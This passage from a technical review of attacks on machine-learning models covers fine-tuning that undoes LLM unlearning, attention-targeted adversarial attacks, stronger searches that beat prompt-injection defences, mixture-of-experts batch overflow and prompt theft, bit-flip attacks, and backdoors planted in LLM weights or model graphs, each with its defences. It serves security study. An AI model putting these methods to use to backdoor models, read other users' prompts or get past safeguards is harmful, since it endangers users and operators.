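| None (original model) | 70 | 75 | 71 | 0.78 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 | 0.76 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24 | 38 | 71 | 0.76 |
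| Random misdirection | 26 | 34 | 57 | 0.68 |
| Random misdirection with latent adversarial training | 32 | 39 | 64 | 0.71 |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28 | 29 | 36 | 0.12 |

Accuracy for the three remaining methods reached 64% to 67% under the best internal attack. Prompts recovered little of the knowledge, but internal attacks brought most models close to the original model's score, so most of the methods had evidently hidden the knowledge without removing it. A single training step on 64 passages from harmless biology papers also raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods, and one step on harmless text can hardly have taught the model the hazardous material.

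Random misdirection makes a model unlearn a subject by scrambling its activations on that subject. Adding latent adversarial training, which trains the model against worst-case changes to a hidden layer, brought no visible benefit here. The model with both scored higher under both kinds of attack, which is worse for an unlearned model. But it also scored higher before any attack, so it is fairer to compare how much each attack raised the score. The best input attack raised it by 7 points with latent adversarial training and 8 without, and the best internal attack raised it by 32 points with and 31 without. These results compare one snapshot of each model and test only one way of combining the two methods.

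Tamper attack resistance trains the model against a simulated attacker who fine-tunes it. It was the only method to withstand most of the fine-tuning, but it ruined the model's fluency, so its low scores may partly reflect general damage.

Che and colleagues' main claim is that 16 steps of fine-tuning, on at most 128 examples, can undo unlearning. They also list runs of 25 and 50 steps on 400 examples, so some results in the benchmark come from longer attacks, though even 50 steps is very little training.

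### Whether the attacks share a cause

Che and colleagues tabulated the results of 11 attacks on each of 65 models and applied principal component analysis, which finds a few scores per model that can approximately reproduce the whole table. The analysis gave more weight to models in which unlearning had worked better. Three scores per model accounted for 89% of the variation. They infer that different attacks exploit related mechanisms.

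The structure of the data makes a high figure likely anyway. The success rates of the five input attacks correlate with one another at 0.78 to 0.97, so the five columns contain little more information than one. Many of the rows are snapshots from the same training run and also resemble each other.

The correlations between input attacks and internal attacks are generally weaker, and the first component mainly separates the two kinds of fine-tuning on biology from everything else. In an appendix, Che and colleagues interpret this as a sign that internal attacks work through different mechanisms. The two readings are compatible if some internal attacks resemble prompts and others don't. Deleting weights and fine-tuning on unrelated text gave results much like those of gradient-free input attacks. The two kinds of fine-tuning on biology differed from each other more than the activation attacks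 differed from prompts.

### Internal attacks as stress tests

Testers can't try every prompt, because Llama 3's vocabulary alone allows about 10¹⁰² strings of 20 tokens. A model's worst behaviour may therefore be worse than anything a search finds. For this reason, Che and colleagues recommend stress-testing even closed models with internal attacks. If these stronger attacks fail to extract a model's hidden knowledge, prompts that nobody has thought of yet will probably fail too.

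Internal attacks also take less computation. The gradient-guided prompt searches ran the model between 2,560 and 25,600 times, while the activation attacks used 600 forward and 600 backward passes, and fine-tuning used far fewer.

On 64 of the 65 models, the better of the two kinds of fine-tuning on biology did at least as well as the best of the five input attacks. To test the claim on an unfamiliar attack, Che and colleagues used a private one from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. Only the team members who work with the institute had access to it. Fine-tuning matched or beat this attack on 60 of the 65 models.

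Fine-tuning thus gives a conservative but very imprecise estimate of the worst that prompts can do. Against representation rerouting, the best prompt reached 28% and fine-tuning reached 66%. The higher figure shows that the knowledge is still in the weights, which matters a great deal if the weights become public, but it greatly overstates what the prompts in the test could extract. Fine-tuning also wrongly ranks the two methods' resistance to prompts, because random misdirection resisted internal attacks better than rerouting did but resisted prompts worse. The estimate is also not a mathematically guaranteed bound like the one for a robust upper part, because nothing ties the size of these weight changes to the effect of a possible prompt.

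The gentler internal attacks, including activation attacks and fine-tuning on unrelated text, are more useful for predicting the success of input attacks because their success correlates with that of prompts. Che and colleagues tested whether they add anything for an evaluator who already has some input attacks. They fitted linear regressions that predict the worst-case success of input attacks from the results of a few other attacks, holding out all models from one unlearning method at a time. With four predictors, allowing internal attacks raised the correlation from r = 0.77 to r = 0.83, which increased the variance explained from 59% to 69%.

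Some of that gain may come from having more combinations to choose from. The comparison is between the best combination of input attacks and the best combination of any attacks. The six input attacks, including the institute's, form 15 sets of four, and all twelve attacks form 495, which include those 15, so the best set from the larger collection could hardly do worse. Che and colleagues also point out that the five best sets of three all contain an internal attack, but so do 200 of the 220 possible sets. However, a wider choice doesn't always help much, since internal attacks brought no consistent gain in predicting the average success of input attacks.

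Che and colleagues also tried to predict results on a different biology test from the institute, but most internal attacks were only weakly informative after the researchers accounted for each model's ordinary score. A stress test on one set of questions may therefore be of little use for predicting results on another, even in the same subject.

A repeat of the study used nine models, most of them trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning beat the best of the five input attacks on eight of them. The exception was a model trained to comply with every request. The results of internal attacks did not correlate reliably with those of input attacks, but they did correlate with those of a commercial attack that works over several conversation turns. Nine models are too few to settle either point.

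All the models in both experiments descend from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The 65 models are also not independent of one another, so Che and colleagues do not treat their p-values as formal tests.

### Other model families and a simpler baseline

*Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2025) tested the predictive claim on 33 models from several families. The study combined six input attacks, which together tried 727 prompts for each of 300 harmful requests, and counted the attack on a request as successful if any prompt worked. It also measured how well three tests that need little compute predicted the result. One perturbed the embeddings, another supplied the start of the model's answer, and the third made the harmful request in plain words.

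Across model families, the embedding attack and the plain request both ranked the models in nearly the same order as the full set of attacks did, with rank correlations of 0.90 and 0.94. The embedding attack predicted actual success rates better than the plain request did, and was the better choice with fewer than 50 requests. It took about 5 seconds per request, compared with about a second for the plain request and about 29 minutes for the full set.

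This weakens the case for using internal attacks as predictors, because a test is only worth running if it does better than the simplest alternative. Che and colleagues' regressions used only the results of attacks, so they don't show whether a model's score without any attack would have predicted as much. However, plain requests rarely succeed on well-defended models, so Beyer and colleagues expect testers to need more and more of them to tell such models apart. Internal attacks may then become relatively more useful.

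Internal attacks also nearly always succeed on other model families. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of them on 21 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 40 trials of different settings for each pair of model and attack. It counted only attacks that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by at most 10%, since a broken model that agrees to everything is of little use to an attacker. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully a model complies with harmful requests, the most effective attack on each model scored above 0.74, even for a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with latent adversarial training. *TamperBench* has no prompt attacks, so it can't show whether the models that resist tampering best also resist adversarial prompts best.

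Models that never learned hazardous material are harder to tamper with. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed hazardous texts from the training data and reports that its models resisted fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens. Independent testers may find a lower limit. According to a review cited in *TamperBench*, papers on tampering defences often report resistance to thousands of steps, but the best defences last only several hundred steps when other groups test them.

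In *Deep Ignorance*, attacks on activations were still "surprisingly effective" against the filtered models on multiple-choice questions, but not when the model had to complete a statement without seeing the options. An activation attack may therefore raise a multiple-choice score partly by helping the model pick out likely answers, without recovering any knowledge. This could explain some of the gains that Che and colleagues measured, since their main test was also multiple-choice.

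## Inputs designed around a component of the architecture

Most architecture-aware input attacks use a component such as attention to search more effectively for the same adversarial inputs that other attacks look for. On some mixture-of-experts models, one user's input can also change the answer to another user's unaltered request.

### Attention scores as the target

When an attacker changes one token, the head's output changes because both the token's value and the attention weights change. The softmax often makes the effect of the weights hard for a gradient search to detect. Suppose the first token in the three-token example had a score of 8 instead of 2. The third token's weight would then be 0.0003, and raising its score from 0 to 1 would increase the weight only to 0.0009, so a gradient search would find almost no benefit in changing that score. But at a score of 9, the third token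 would receive 73% of the attention and flip the verdict.

Lovisotto and colleagues found that in image transformers, the gradient through the attention weights was typically about a twentieth the size of the gradient through the values. Projected gradient descent therefore mainly changes the values and does little to change where the model attends.

The 2022 attack Attention-Fool adds a term to the loss that measures the average dot product of all the queries with the key of an adversarial patch. The term uses the products before the softmax, so its gradient doesn't vanish when the patch starts with little attention. The attack computes this average for each head in each layer and combines the results with a smooth maximum, log Σ eˣ, because a plain average could favour small changes in many heads over taking all the attention in a few. A variant uses only the query of the class token, an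 extra token that collects information for the model's answer.

Training seems to make this kind of capture easier. In the first layer of ViT-B, a common vision transformer, the matrix that turns pairs of tokens into attention scores could stretch a vector by a factor of at most 0.8 in an untrained model and 61 in a trained one. In a simplified model of attention, larger weights mean that a smaller change to one token is enough to make nearly all the queries attend to it.

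Lovisotto and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 photographs, with full access to the models. The patch was a visible 16 × 16 pixel square in the top left corner, which covers 0.5% of a 224 × 224 pixel image. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent. ViT and DeiT are families of vision transformers, which cut an image into squares and treat each square as a token. "384" marks versions for larger images. The attention term is the class-token variant. Momentum makes each step of the search partly follow the direction of earlier steps.

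| Model | No attack | Output loss | Output loss and attention term | Output loss with momentum | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 85.0 | 13.5 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 0.1 |
| ViT-B-384 | 86.4 | 31.2 | 13.0 | 13.2 | 1.9 |
| DeiT-T | 69.4 | 19.8 | 11.7 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| DeiT-B | 82.0 | 36.0 | 33.7 | 16.8 | 13.1 |
| DeiT-B-384 | 82.0 | 58.8 | 57.2 | 41.7 | 40.6 |

The attention term helped on all five models. But momentum, which is unrelated to attention, helped about as much on the two ViT models and far more on the DeiT models. The softmax was evidently only one reason the ordinary attack was weak.

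The effect was stronger on DETR, which finds and labels the objects in a picture. A convolutional network turns the picture into a grid of tokens, which a transformer processes. The usual score for detectors is mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards correct labels on accurately placed boxes. Lovisotto and colleagues targeted a single key, out of at least 625, in the transformer's first layer. On a DETR with a 101-layer convolutional network, a 64 × 64 pixel patch optimised for the output loss cut mAP from 54.4 to 31.8. Adding the attention term cut it to 2.1, and the attention term alone did equally well. The scoring ignored boxes that lay mostly under the patch, so the drop came from objects elsewhere in the picture.

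The advantage was less reliable on a version with a 50-layer network. There, the output loss left 34.9, the attention term alone left 29.5, and the combination left 21.0. With a smaller patch of 48 × 48 pixels, the attention term alone was no better than the output loss.

### Faint changes to the whole picture

Later attacks on detectors change every pixel slightly instead of adding a visible patch. *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* (Yahn, Tekin and colleagues, 2025) presents one called AFOG (Attention-Focused Offensive Gradient). The "attention" in its name is a map that the attack learns, with one number per pixel that strengthens or weakens the perturbation there. AFOG doesn't target the model's own attention. It updates both the map and the perturbation using the gradient of an ordinary output loss, which combines errors in the boxes and in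 the labels.

With a limit of 8/255 per pixel and ten steps, AFOG cut the mAP of DETR-R50, the version with the 50-layer network, from 42.1 to 4.1. Learning the map improved the attack by 15.1% on average, and by up to 30.6%, compared with the same attack without it. AFOG also works on detectors without attention. It cut the mAP of SSD-300, a convolutional detector, from 76.1 to 0.5.

Yahn and colleagues noticed that DETR's attention lost its structure as the attack progressed, but kept it in images where the attack failed. *Corrupting Attention*, published by Jayasundara and colleagues in August 2026, makes this side effect the objective. Its search pushes the attention scores of tokens inside detected objects towards a chosen pattern, without targeting the detections themselves.

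With AFOG's budget and number of steps, an attack that aimed to make all the attention scores equal before the softmax reduced DETR-R50's mAP to 0.97. Three other targets, such as reversing the order of the scores, reduced it to between 1.3 and 2.6, while random noise of the same size left it at 39.9. Aiming for equal attention weights after the softmax reduced it only to 7.96. This supports Lovisotto and colleagues' explanation of why ordinary attacks are weak.

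Jayasundara and colleagues report a fourfold improvement over AFOG on DETR-R50, but they compare their attack only with AFOG's general version. Yahn and colleagues also tested AFOG-V, which changes the output loss to make the detector return no objects. The table compares the three attacks. The last column is for equal scores, and all figures are mAP.

| Detector | No attack | AFOG | AFOG-V | Attention scores |
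|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR-R50 | 42.1 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 0.97 |
| DETR-R101 | 43.5 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 0.93 |
| DINO, R50 | 49.2 | 5.3 | 1.5 | 4.18 |
| DINO, ConvNeXt | 55.4 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 3.98 |
| DINO, Swin-L | 56.8 | 7.3 | 2.4 | 4.73 |
| DINO, InternImage | 56.9 | 7.3 | 2.8 | 5.75 |
| DINO, FocalNet | 58.5 | 7.3 | 2.5 | 4.12 |
| DINO, EVA | 62.1 | 12.2 | 4.1 | 11.56 |

The attention attack is clearly strongest on the two DETR models, in which every token can attend to every other. AFOG-V did more damage on the six DINO detectors, in which each token attends to only a few sampled points. The choice of target also matters, since reversing the scores brought the Swin-L detector down to 1.44, lower than AFOG-V did, and the same might be true of the others. Attacking attention can work better than attacking the output, but a better-chosen output loss did more damage on most of these detectors.

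Jayasundara and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in attention itself, since four different ways of corrupting it all worked. But the altered pixels also change the values and everything else the model computes from the picture, any of which might contribute to the failure. An internal attack could separate the causes by keeping the values from the original picture and replacing only the attention weights with the corrupted ones.

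### Stronger tests of prompt-injection defences

Prompt injection hides instructions in material that a language model reads, such as a web page. Some developers fine-tune their models to ignore instructions that arrive this way. In *May I have your Attention?* (2025), Pandya, Labunets and colleagues tested two such defences, StruQ and SecAlign, with full access to the weights and the prompt.

The standard test searches for inserted text that makes the attacker's chosen output more probable. Pandya and colleagues found that its gradients guided the search little better than picking candidate words at random. They instead began by optimising a loss based on attention, then used the result as the starting point for the standard search. With the same number of steps, this raised the attack success rate against SecAlign in all eight combinations of model and length of inserted text. The new method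 took about twice as long, which slightly favours it in the comparison, and the test covered only 40 examples with one simple target. Even so, the near-zero attack success rates against SecAlign in earlier tests were partly due to a poor search.

### How one request displaces another

In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers have several feed-forward networks side by side, called experts. A small network called the router scores the experts for each token and usually sends the token only to the one or few with the highest scores. This lets the model have many more weights without using them all on every token.

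For efficiency, servers process several users' requests together in a batch. Some software limits how many tokens each expert processes per batch, because fixed sizes suit the hardware. Tokens over the limit either go to another expert or skip the expert step and continue unchanged to the next layer, through the same kind of bypass that surrounds the attention step.

Suppose a layer has one expert with a capacity of two tokens, filled in batch order. Each token is a single number z. The expert computes −2z and the layer adds this to z, so the layer outputs −z for a token that reaches the expert and z for one that doesn't. The victim's text consists of the tokens 1 and 2, and the model classifies it as positive if the two outputs add up to more than zero.

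| Order of the batch | Victim's tokens that reach the expert | Sum of the victim's outputs | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim alone | Both | −1 − 2 = −3 | Negative |
| One attacker token, then the victim | The first | −1 + 2 = +1 | Positive |
| Two attacker tokens, then the victim | Neither | 1 + 2 = +3 | Positive |
| The victim, then two attacker tokens | Both | −1 − 2 = −3 | Negative |

The victim's text and the model's weights are the same in every row. In a model with several experts, the attacker must also find tokens that the router sends to the expert the victim needs.

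### The overflow experiment

Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, demonstrated the effect on Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model with eight experts per layer, two of which process each token. Mixtral normally has no capacity limit, which makes it immune, so they added one. They set each expert's capacity to

C · k · N / n

where N is the number of tokens in the batch, n the number of experts and k the number of experts per token. If the router spread the tokens evenly, each expert would receive k · N / n of them, so C measures the slack. The batch had eight requests of 12 tokens each. With C = 1.6, the capacity was 1.6 × 2 × 96 / 8, or about 38 tokens.

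The victim's request was "Solve the following equation: 1+1=", and the attacker wrote the other seven requests. A random search changed up to 35 of the attacker's 84 tokens at a time and kept any change that made the correct answer less likely. After 60 rounds, the attacker's tokens had filled one expert and displaced one of the victim's tokens. The model's most likely answer changed from "2" to "1".

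Before the attack, the model only slightly favored "2", giving it a probability of 25.9% compared with about 20% for "1". When Hayes and colleagues combined the same attacking requests with two other sums, one of the two answers became wrong. The attack failed when C was 2 or more, and *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), a study of how to configure these models, reports that 2 is a common setting. It also failed when the victim came first in the batch.

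The attack consists entirely of submitting text, so in one sense the attacker needs only query access. But the experiment also let the attacker fill the rest of the batch, keep the victim's request last in every attempt, and use the model's scores for the victim's next word. An ordinary customer of a shared service has none of these advantages. Hayes and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and leave open whether it poses a practical risk.

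Only removing the limit, or setting it as high as the number of tokens in the batch, fully prevents the attack. Hayes and colleagues also suggest allowing more slack, shuffling the batch, or drawing experts at random in proportion to the router's scores. The random search failed against each of these partial defences, but an attack designed for a particular one might still succeed. For sensitive requests, an operator could also run the model twice with the batch in different orders and investigate if the answers differ.

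### Reading another user's prompt

Displacement can also reveal what another user wrote. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts*, studied expert-choice routing, in which each expert picks the tokens with the highest router scores from the whole batch. Their attack recovers a message one token at a time:

1. Fill an expert's list with other tokens until only one place is left.
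2. Submit the part of the victim's message recovered so far, followed by a guess at the next token.
3. Send the batch twice, once with the victim's message before the guess and once after it.
4. Compare the two outputs for the attacker's own text.

If the guess is right, it has the same score as the victim's token, and the software gives the place to whichever comes first. A wrong guess has a different score, so the order makes no difference. The attacker can therefore confirm a guess by checking whether their own output changes with the order. This requires less access than the overflow experiment, because the attacker never needs to see the victim's output.

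The attack recovered 996 of 1,000 common English words, using about 100 queries to the target model per letter. But Yona and colleagues tested it only on the first two layers of Mixtral, which they had converted to expert-choice routing, and they rounded some numbers to make ties occur. The attacker had a copy of the model, controlled the batch, and guessed only among lower-case letters and the space.

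The copy is necessary because other displaced tokens can also change the output. To rule out those tokens as the cause, the attacker has to work out which experts the guessed token passed through. With eight experts per layer, there are up to 2¹⁶ = 65,536 combinations for two layers, and up to 2²⁵⁶ for all 32 of Mixtral's layers. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the attack infeasible against real systems, though they expect better methods to make it more efficient. They recommend keeping different users' data independent within a batch, and suggest randomly varying the capacity, the order or the routing to disrupt the precise arrangement the attack requires. These models mix requests as part of their normal design, unlike a graph that someone has altered to leak data across a batch.

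### Whether current models are exposed

Both attacks depend on a capacity limit, and much current software for language models works without one. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes a widely used training library in which experts process every token by default, though capacity limits and expert-choice routing are available as options. A model's exposure therefore depends on its configuration, which users of a closed service usually can't see.

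Removing the limit exposes a different weakness. *RepetitionCurse* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack using prompts that repeat one token many times. The router sends all the copies to the same few experts, so the chips that hold those experts become overloaded while the others wait. On servers with eight chips, batches made up entirely of these prompts lengthened the wait for the first word of a reply by 20% to 148%. Such batches also delay the requests queued behind them. When the attacker supplied half of each batch, the wait increased by 7% to 65%. This attack is much more practical than the other two because the attacker needs no knowledge of the model and no control over the batch, but it delays answers without changing them.

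Operators may also bring limits back for efficiency. *Capacity-Aware Inference* (2025) proposes dropping surplus tokens to relieve overloaded experts, which would again let one request affect another. Many vision models already have limits that depend on batch size, and *Capacity Overflow* (Zou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses such a limit to activate a backdoor planted by a malicious supplier. *MoEcho* (2025) shows that even when no tokens are dropped, an attacker on the same hardware can learn something about a user's text from the load on the experts.

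### A better search or a new class

The attention-based attacks choose from the same set of inputs as an attack on the output loss. With a budget of 8/255 per pixel, for example, the most damaging picture is the same whatever the search method. A mathematical guarantee that covers every picture within the budget therefore covers these attacks, which can only overturn robustness estimates based on a weaker search. The same is true of the latent attack by Kumari and colleagues, which looks for pixels that reproduce a damaging internal change. *Misrouter* (2026) steers a mixture-of-experts model's routing through prompts alone, whereas earlier attacks on routing usually modified the model.

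Overflow doesn't fit that argument, because the output depends on the whole batch. A guarantee for a single request means that the answer stays the same under any small change to that request. In the example with a capacity of two, the victim's answer changes even though the victim's request doesn't. A useful guarantee would have to hold for every set of requests that might share the batch.

Overflow is still an input-space attack. As with HijackKV, however, the attacker's text is not in the request that goes wrong, so filtering the victim's text doesn't help. The operator has to stop requests from competing for places, either by removing the limit on places or by never batching different customers' requests together.

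## Attacks on memory and on model files

Researchers have flipped bits in the memory of real graphics cards and reduced the accuracy of image classifiers to the level of guessing. The most dramatic results for language models come from flips made in software, which show how fragile the models are but not that an intruder could reach the right bits. An attacker who alters a model's file needs no special hardware and only has to get someone to download it. Defences against both attacks check that the model computes what it should, so they don't protect against adversarial inputs.

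### Why one bit can matter

Computers usually store a weight as a sign bit, a group of exponent bits that set its scale, and fraction bits that hold its digits. In the 32-bit format, flipping the highest exponent bit of a number smaller than 1 multiplies it by 2¹²⁸. A weight of 0.9 becomes about 3.1 × 10³⁸, close to the largest number the format can hold. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (Lin, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives that result for a weight of 1.5, but 1.5 actually becomes "not a number", because the format reserves the new exponent for infinity and invalid results. Flipping the lowest fraction bit of 1.5 changes it by only about 10⁻⁷.

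In half precision, the same flip multiplies a small weight by 65,536, so 0.02 becomes about 1,311. A layer adds up many products of weights and activations, so one weight that large can contribute more to the sum than all the others combined. Every later layer then works from the distorted sum.

Weights stored as 8-bit integers are less vulnerable to bit flips. Each weight has only 256 possible values, and flipping one bit changes it by at most half of that range. According to *TFL*, attacks on 8-bit models therefore usually need more flips.

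### From image classifiers to language models

*BitFlipScope* (Karamat, Saif and Chamon, 2025) reviews the early attacks. In 2019, a search guided by gradients found 13 bits that, when flipped, cut the accuracy of ResNet-18, an image classifier, from 69.8% to 0.1%. *BitFlipScope* classes this as a hardware attack, but the flips seem to have been simulated. Another 2019 study, *Terminal Brain Damage*, also simulated its flips, according to *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025). It found that almost half of a network's weights were vulnerable to a single damaging flip.

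A 2020 attack used Rowhammer to flip bits in a computer's main memory and compromised 11 networks with 2 to 24 flips each. Two flips lowered the accuracy of MobileNet-V2, a compact image classifier, by more than 75%.

A few bit flips can ruin a language model, even though language models have hundreds of times as many weights and researchers once expected the redundancy to protect them. In 2024, an attack called GenBFA cut the accuracy of an 8-bit Llama 3 8B from 67.3% to zero with three flips made in software. *SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025) reduced the number to one. It attacked seven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, also in software. Qwen3-14B, for example, fell from 77% to 0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

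SBFA considers only flips that keep a weight within its layer's normal range, so a check for extreme values would miss them. It scores each candidate by multiplying the gradient of the loss by the size of the change, then tries the 100 most promising bits. In Qwen3-14B, flipping any one of 40 bits pushed accuracy below the 25% expected from guessing.

A model that scores 0% on a four-option multiple-choice test has stopped giving usable answers, since random guessing would score about 25%. SBFA is stealthy only against inspection of the weights, because anyone who reads the output would notice that something is wrong.

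Newer attacks are designed to keep the output plausible. In an example from *TFL*, the altered model names William Henry Harrison as the first president of the United States but still answers unrelated questions correctly. *TFL* also cites PrisonBreak, an attack that removes a model's refusals with fewer than 25 bit flips.

The Groundhog attack makes a mixture-of-experts model keep writing, which raises the bill for customers who pay by the token. In these models, a few experts are especially active when the model is about to end its answer. Flipping bits in the router steers tokens away from those experts. In the most severe cases, answers became 87 times as long. But the paper's main figure, an average increase of 5,912%, comes from switching experts off by hand, which Lin and colleagues treat as an upper limit on the effect of bit flips. They ran the experiments on A100 graphics cards.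 The GPUHammer tests produced no flips on that type of card, so the Groundhog flips were presumably software edits too.

### Flips in the memory of graphics cards

In *GPUHammer*, Lin and colleagues produced the first Rowhammer bit flips on a separate graphics card. They tested four memory banks on each of three NVIDIA cards, for about 30 hours per bank, with error correction off. They found eight flips on the A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out. They found none on a laptop RTX 3080 or on the A100, a data-centre card that uses a different type of memory (HBM).

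The attacker in this study is an ordinary user whose programs take turns with the victim's on the same card. The attacker can't choose which bits flip, because each chip has its own weak cells, so they must get the victim's weights stored over one of those cells. Lin and colleagues tried four of the eight flips on five image classifiers in half precision. Two hit the highest exponent bit of a weight and cut ResNet-50's accuracy from 80.3% to below 0.1%, no better than guessing among 1,000 labels. The other two hit fraction bits and changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points on every model.

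These are the worst results from 50 attempts per model, each flipping a bit in a different weight. Eight attempts were enough to destroy more than 99% of the accuracy on average. Models with 32-bit weights lost little accuracy, because none of the available flips fell on a weight's highest exponent bit.

| Attack | Model | Bits flipped | Damage | Where the flips took place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
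| Gradient-guided search, 2019 | ResNet-18 | 13 | Accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1% | Apparently software |
| Rowhammer attack, 2020 | MobileNet-V2 | 2 | Accuracy loss of more than 75% | Physical main memory |
| GenBFA, 2024 | Llama 3 8B, 8-bit | 3 | Accuracy from 67.3% to 0% | Software |
| GPUHammer, 2025 | ResNet-50 | 1 | Accuracy from 80.3% to below 0.1% | Physical graphics memory |
| SBFA, 2025 | Qwen3-14B | 1 | Accuracy from 77% to 0% | Software |
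| TFL, 2026 | Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama models | Fewer than 50 | Chosen false answers | Apparently software |

The number of flips needed matters less than whether an attacker can cause those particular flips. GPUHammer found about 16 weak cells per gigabyte, or one bit in 500 million. If Qwen3-14B were placed at random in such memory, the chance of any of its 40 critical bits landing on a weak cell would be about one in 13 million.

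In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) found far more weak cells by using a more intense form of hammering, which produced about 114,000 flips per gigabyte on an A6000 and 378,000 on an A5000. At the A6000's rate, the same chance rises to about one in 1,900, and an attacker may be able to try many placements. An attack like *TFL* that needs to flip dozens of particular bits is still far harder, because all of those bits have to land on weak cells.

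### Error correction and checks on stored weights

The standard remedy is error-correcting memory. The version on these cards corrects one wrong bit in each 16-byte block and detects two. None of the eight bit flips in GPUHammer shared a block with another, so error correction would have repaired them all. It is off by default on cards like the A6000, where enabling it took up about 6.5% of the memory and slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%.

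NVIDIA recommends turning error correction on, but the GPUThor results show that this is not always enough. Lin and colleagues tested four banks on each of four cards with error correction off, and found 387 double flips and 2 triple flips within single blocks. With error correction on, the A6000 had an uncorrectable double flip about once an hour, and each one made the card unusable until someone reset it. Triple flips are rarer but more dangerous, because the memory may "correct" the block to a wrong value without reporting an error.

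Lin and colleagues also used such errors to gain administrator control of the host computer while error correction was on. The attack did not work on the cards they tested that use HBM or newer graphics memory. They recommend stronger error-correcting codes and memory that counts how often a program accesses each row. Administrators can also watch for a sudden rise in corrected errors, although the card's counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors.

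On some NVIDIA cards, cloud companies can also divide the memory so that two customers never share a bank. This blocks the attack in *GPUHammer* even if the memory has weak cells.

Software can check the weights while the model runs, which a checksum of the file on disk can't do. Karamat and colleagues describe several methods. One replaces the lowest bit of each weight with a parity bit, chosen to make the number of ones even. A single flip makes the number odd, and the program then sets the weight to zero. Two flips in the same weight would keep the number even, so the program would miss them.

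Another method, LM-Fix, regularly runs a fixed test input through a language model and compares the result with a stored one. This takes less computation than comparing billions of weights, but it misses bit flips that don't change the test result, and an attacker who knows the test can look for such flips. *BitFlipScope* finds the damaged layers after an attack, either by comparing activations with those of a clean copy or by slightly changing each layer's influence and looking for an unusual response.

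### Altered checkpoints

An attacker who publishes a model file, or checkpoint, can change any weight in it without Rowhammer. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) added hidden triggers to open language models by repeatedly adjusting a few rows of weights. Altering Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, took 300 steps and less than six minutes on a high-end consumer graphics card. The altered copy writes "PWNED" when the prompt contains a chosen trigger. It differs from the original in roughly 5,600 of its 2.78 billion parameters, or about 0.0002%.

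The altered Phi-2 and the original had the same most likely next token on all eight ordinary prompts tested. That is a small test, and Phi-2 was the only one of six models whose behaviour stayed that close to the original's. Phi-4-mini also learned the trigger, but a user would quickly notice the change, because its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 33 to 10,894.

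Eight of the 18 models tested produced the marker in the main runs, and two more did so after larger edits. Tanveer also trained some models to write a request to run a program. Whether such a request does harm depends on the software around the model, which may block it.

A checksum is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one bit of the file changes the code. It protects users if they get it from the original developer through a channel the attacker doesn't control. But an attacker who publishes an altered model under a new name can supply a matching checksum and a valid signature, which prove only that the file is the one the attacker published. Provenance checks show who made the file, but the user still has to decide whether to trust that person.

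Comparing an altered model with a trusted original shows where the weights differ. In Phi-2, the edited rows stood out. The same check flagged a model that Tanveer had fine-tuned for a harmless purpose, so unusual weights don't prove there was an attack.

Tanveer's scanner looks for triggers without needing the original model. It labelled four of five altered models "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious", but it also labelled all 17 clean models "suspicious". It can help an investigator find a trigger but can't certify that a model is safe. Tanveer refined the scanner's rules on some of these same models, so the scanner may do worse on new ones.

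Rounding the weights to four bits removed the marker in every case tested. An attacker who expected the rounding might be able to choose edits that survive it.

### Backdoors in the graph

Replacing all the weights would remove Tanveer's triggers, but not a backdoor in the computational graph. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) gave an image classifier an extra path from the input picture directly to a late layer. The backdoor's trigger is a 3 × 3-pixel black-and-white checkerboard in a corner of the picture.

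The added path measures how much white and how much black each small window of the picture contains, then multiplies the two. The product is large only if the window contains both. When the trigger is present, the path adds a number to the late layer's activations that is huge enough to outweigh the effect of the rest of the picture. Otherwise it adds almost nothing.

None of these operations has learned weights, so training can't change them. Later layers are also unlikely to learn to cancel their effect, because the added path stays inactive on ordinary pictures. They could learn to do so if the detector often fired by mistake, so Bober-Irizar and colleagues designed it to ignore plain white areas.

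They tested this by resetting all the weights of a backdoored classifier and training it on a different task, recognising 12 celebrities. The trigger still reduced accuracy to chance, and in one example the classifier labelled every picture as Will Smith. Two backdoors stored in weights had no effect after the same treatment. In *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025) report that a later architectural backdoor still worked 96.2% of the time after full retraining on ImageNet, compared with less than 2% for a backdoor in the weights.

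The original attack doesn't let the attacker choose which wrong answer the model gives, because the added number affects all the classes in the same way and the attacker doesn't know what weights the victim will end up with. Targeted attacks need a path that affects the classes differently.

Bober-Irizar and colleagues suggest rejecting any graph in which a path from input to output has no learned weights. The rule is sound for the backdoor they built, but a reviewer has to spot the path first. Childress and colleagues cite a study in which only 37% of professional reviewers noticed an added subgraph. They also describe ImpNet, a backdoor that the compiler inserts when it translates the model for a particular machine. This backdoor doesn't appear in the source code, so the check has to cover the compiled model.

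### One user's request in another user's answer

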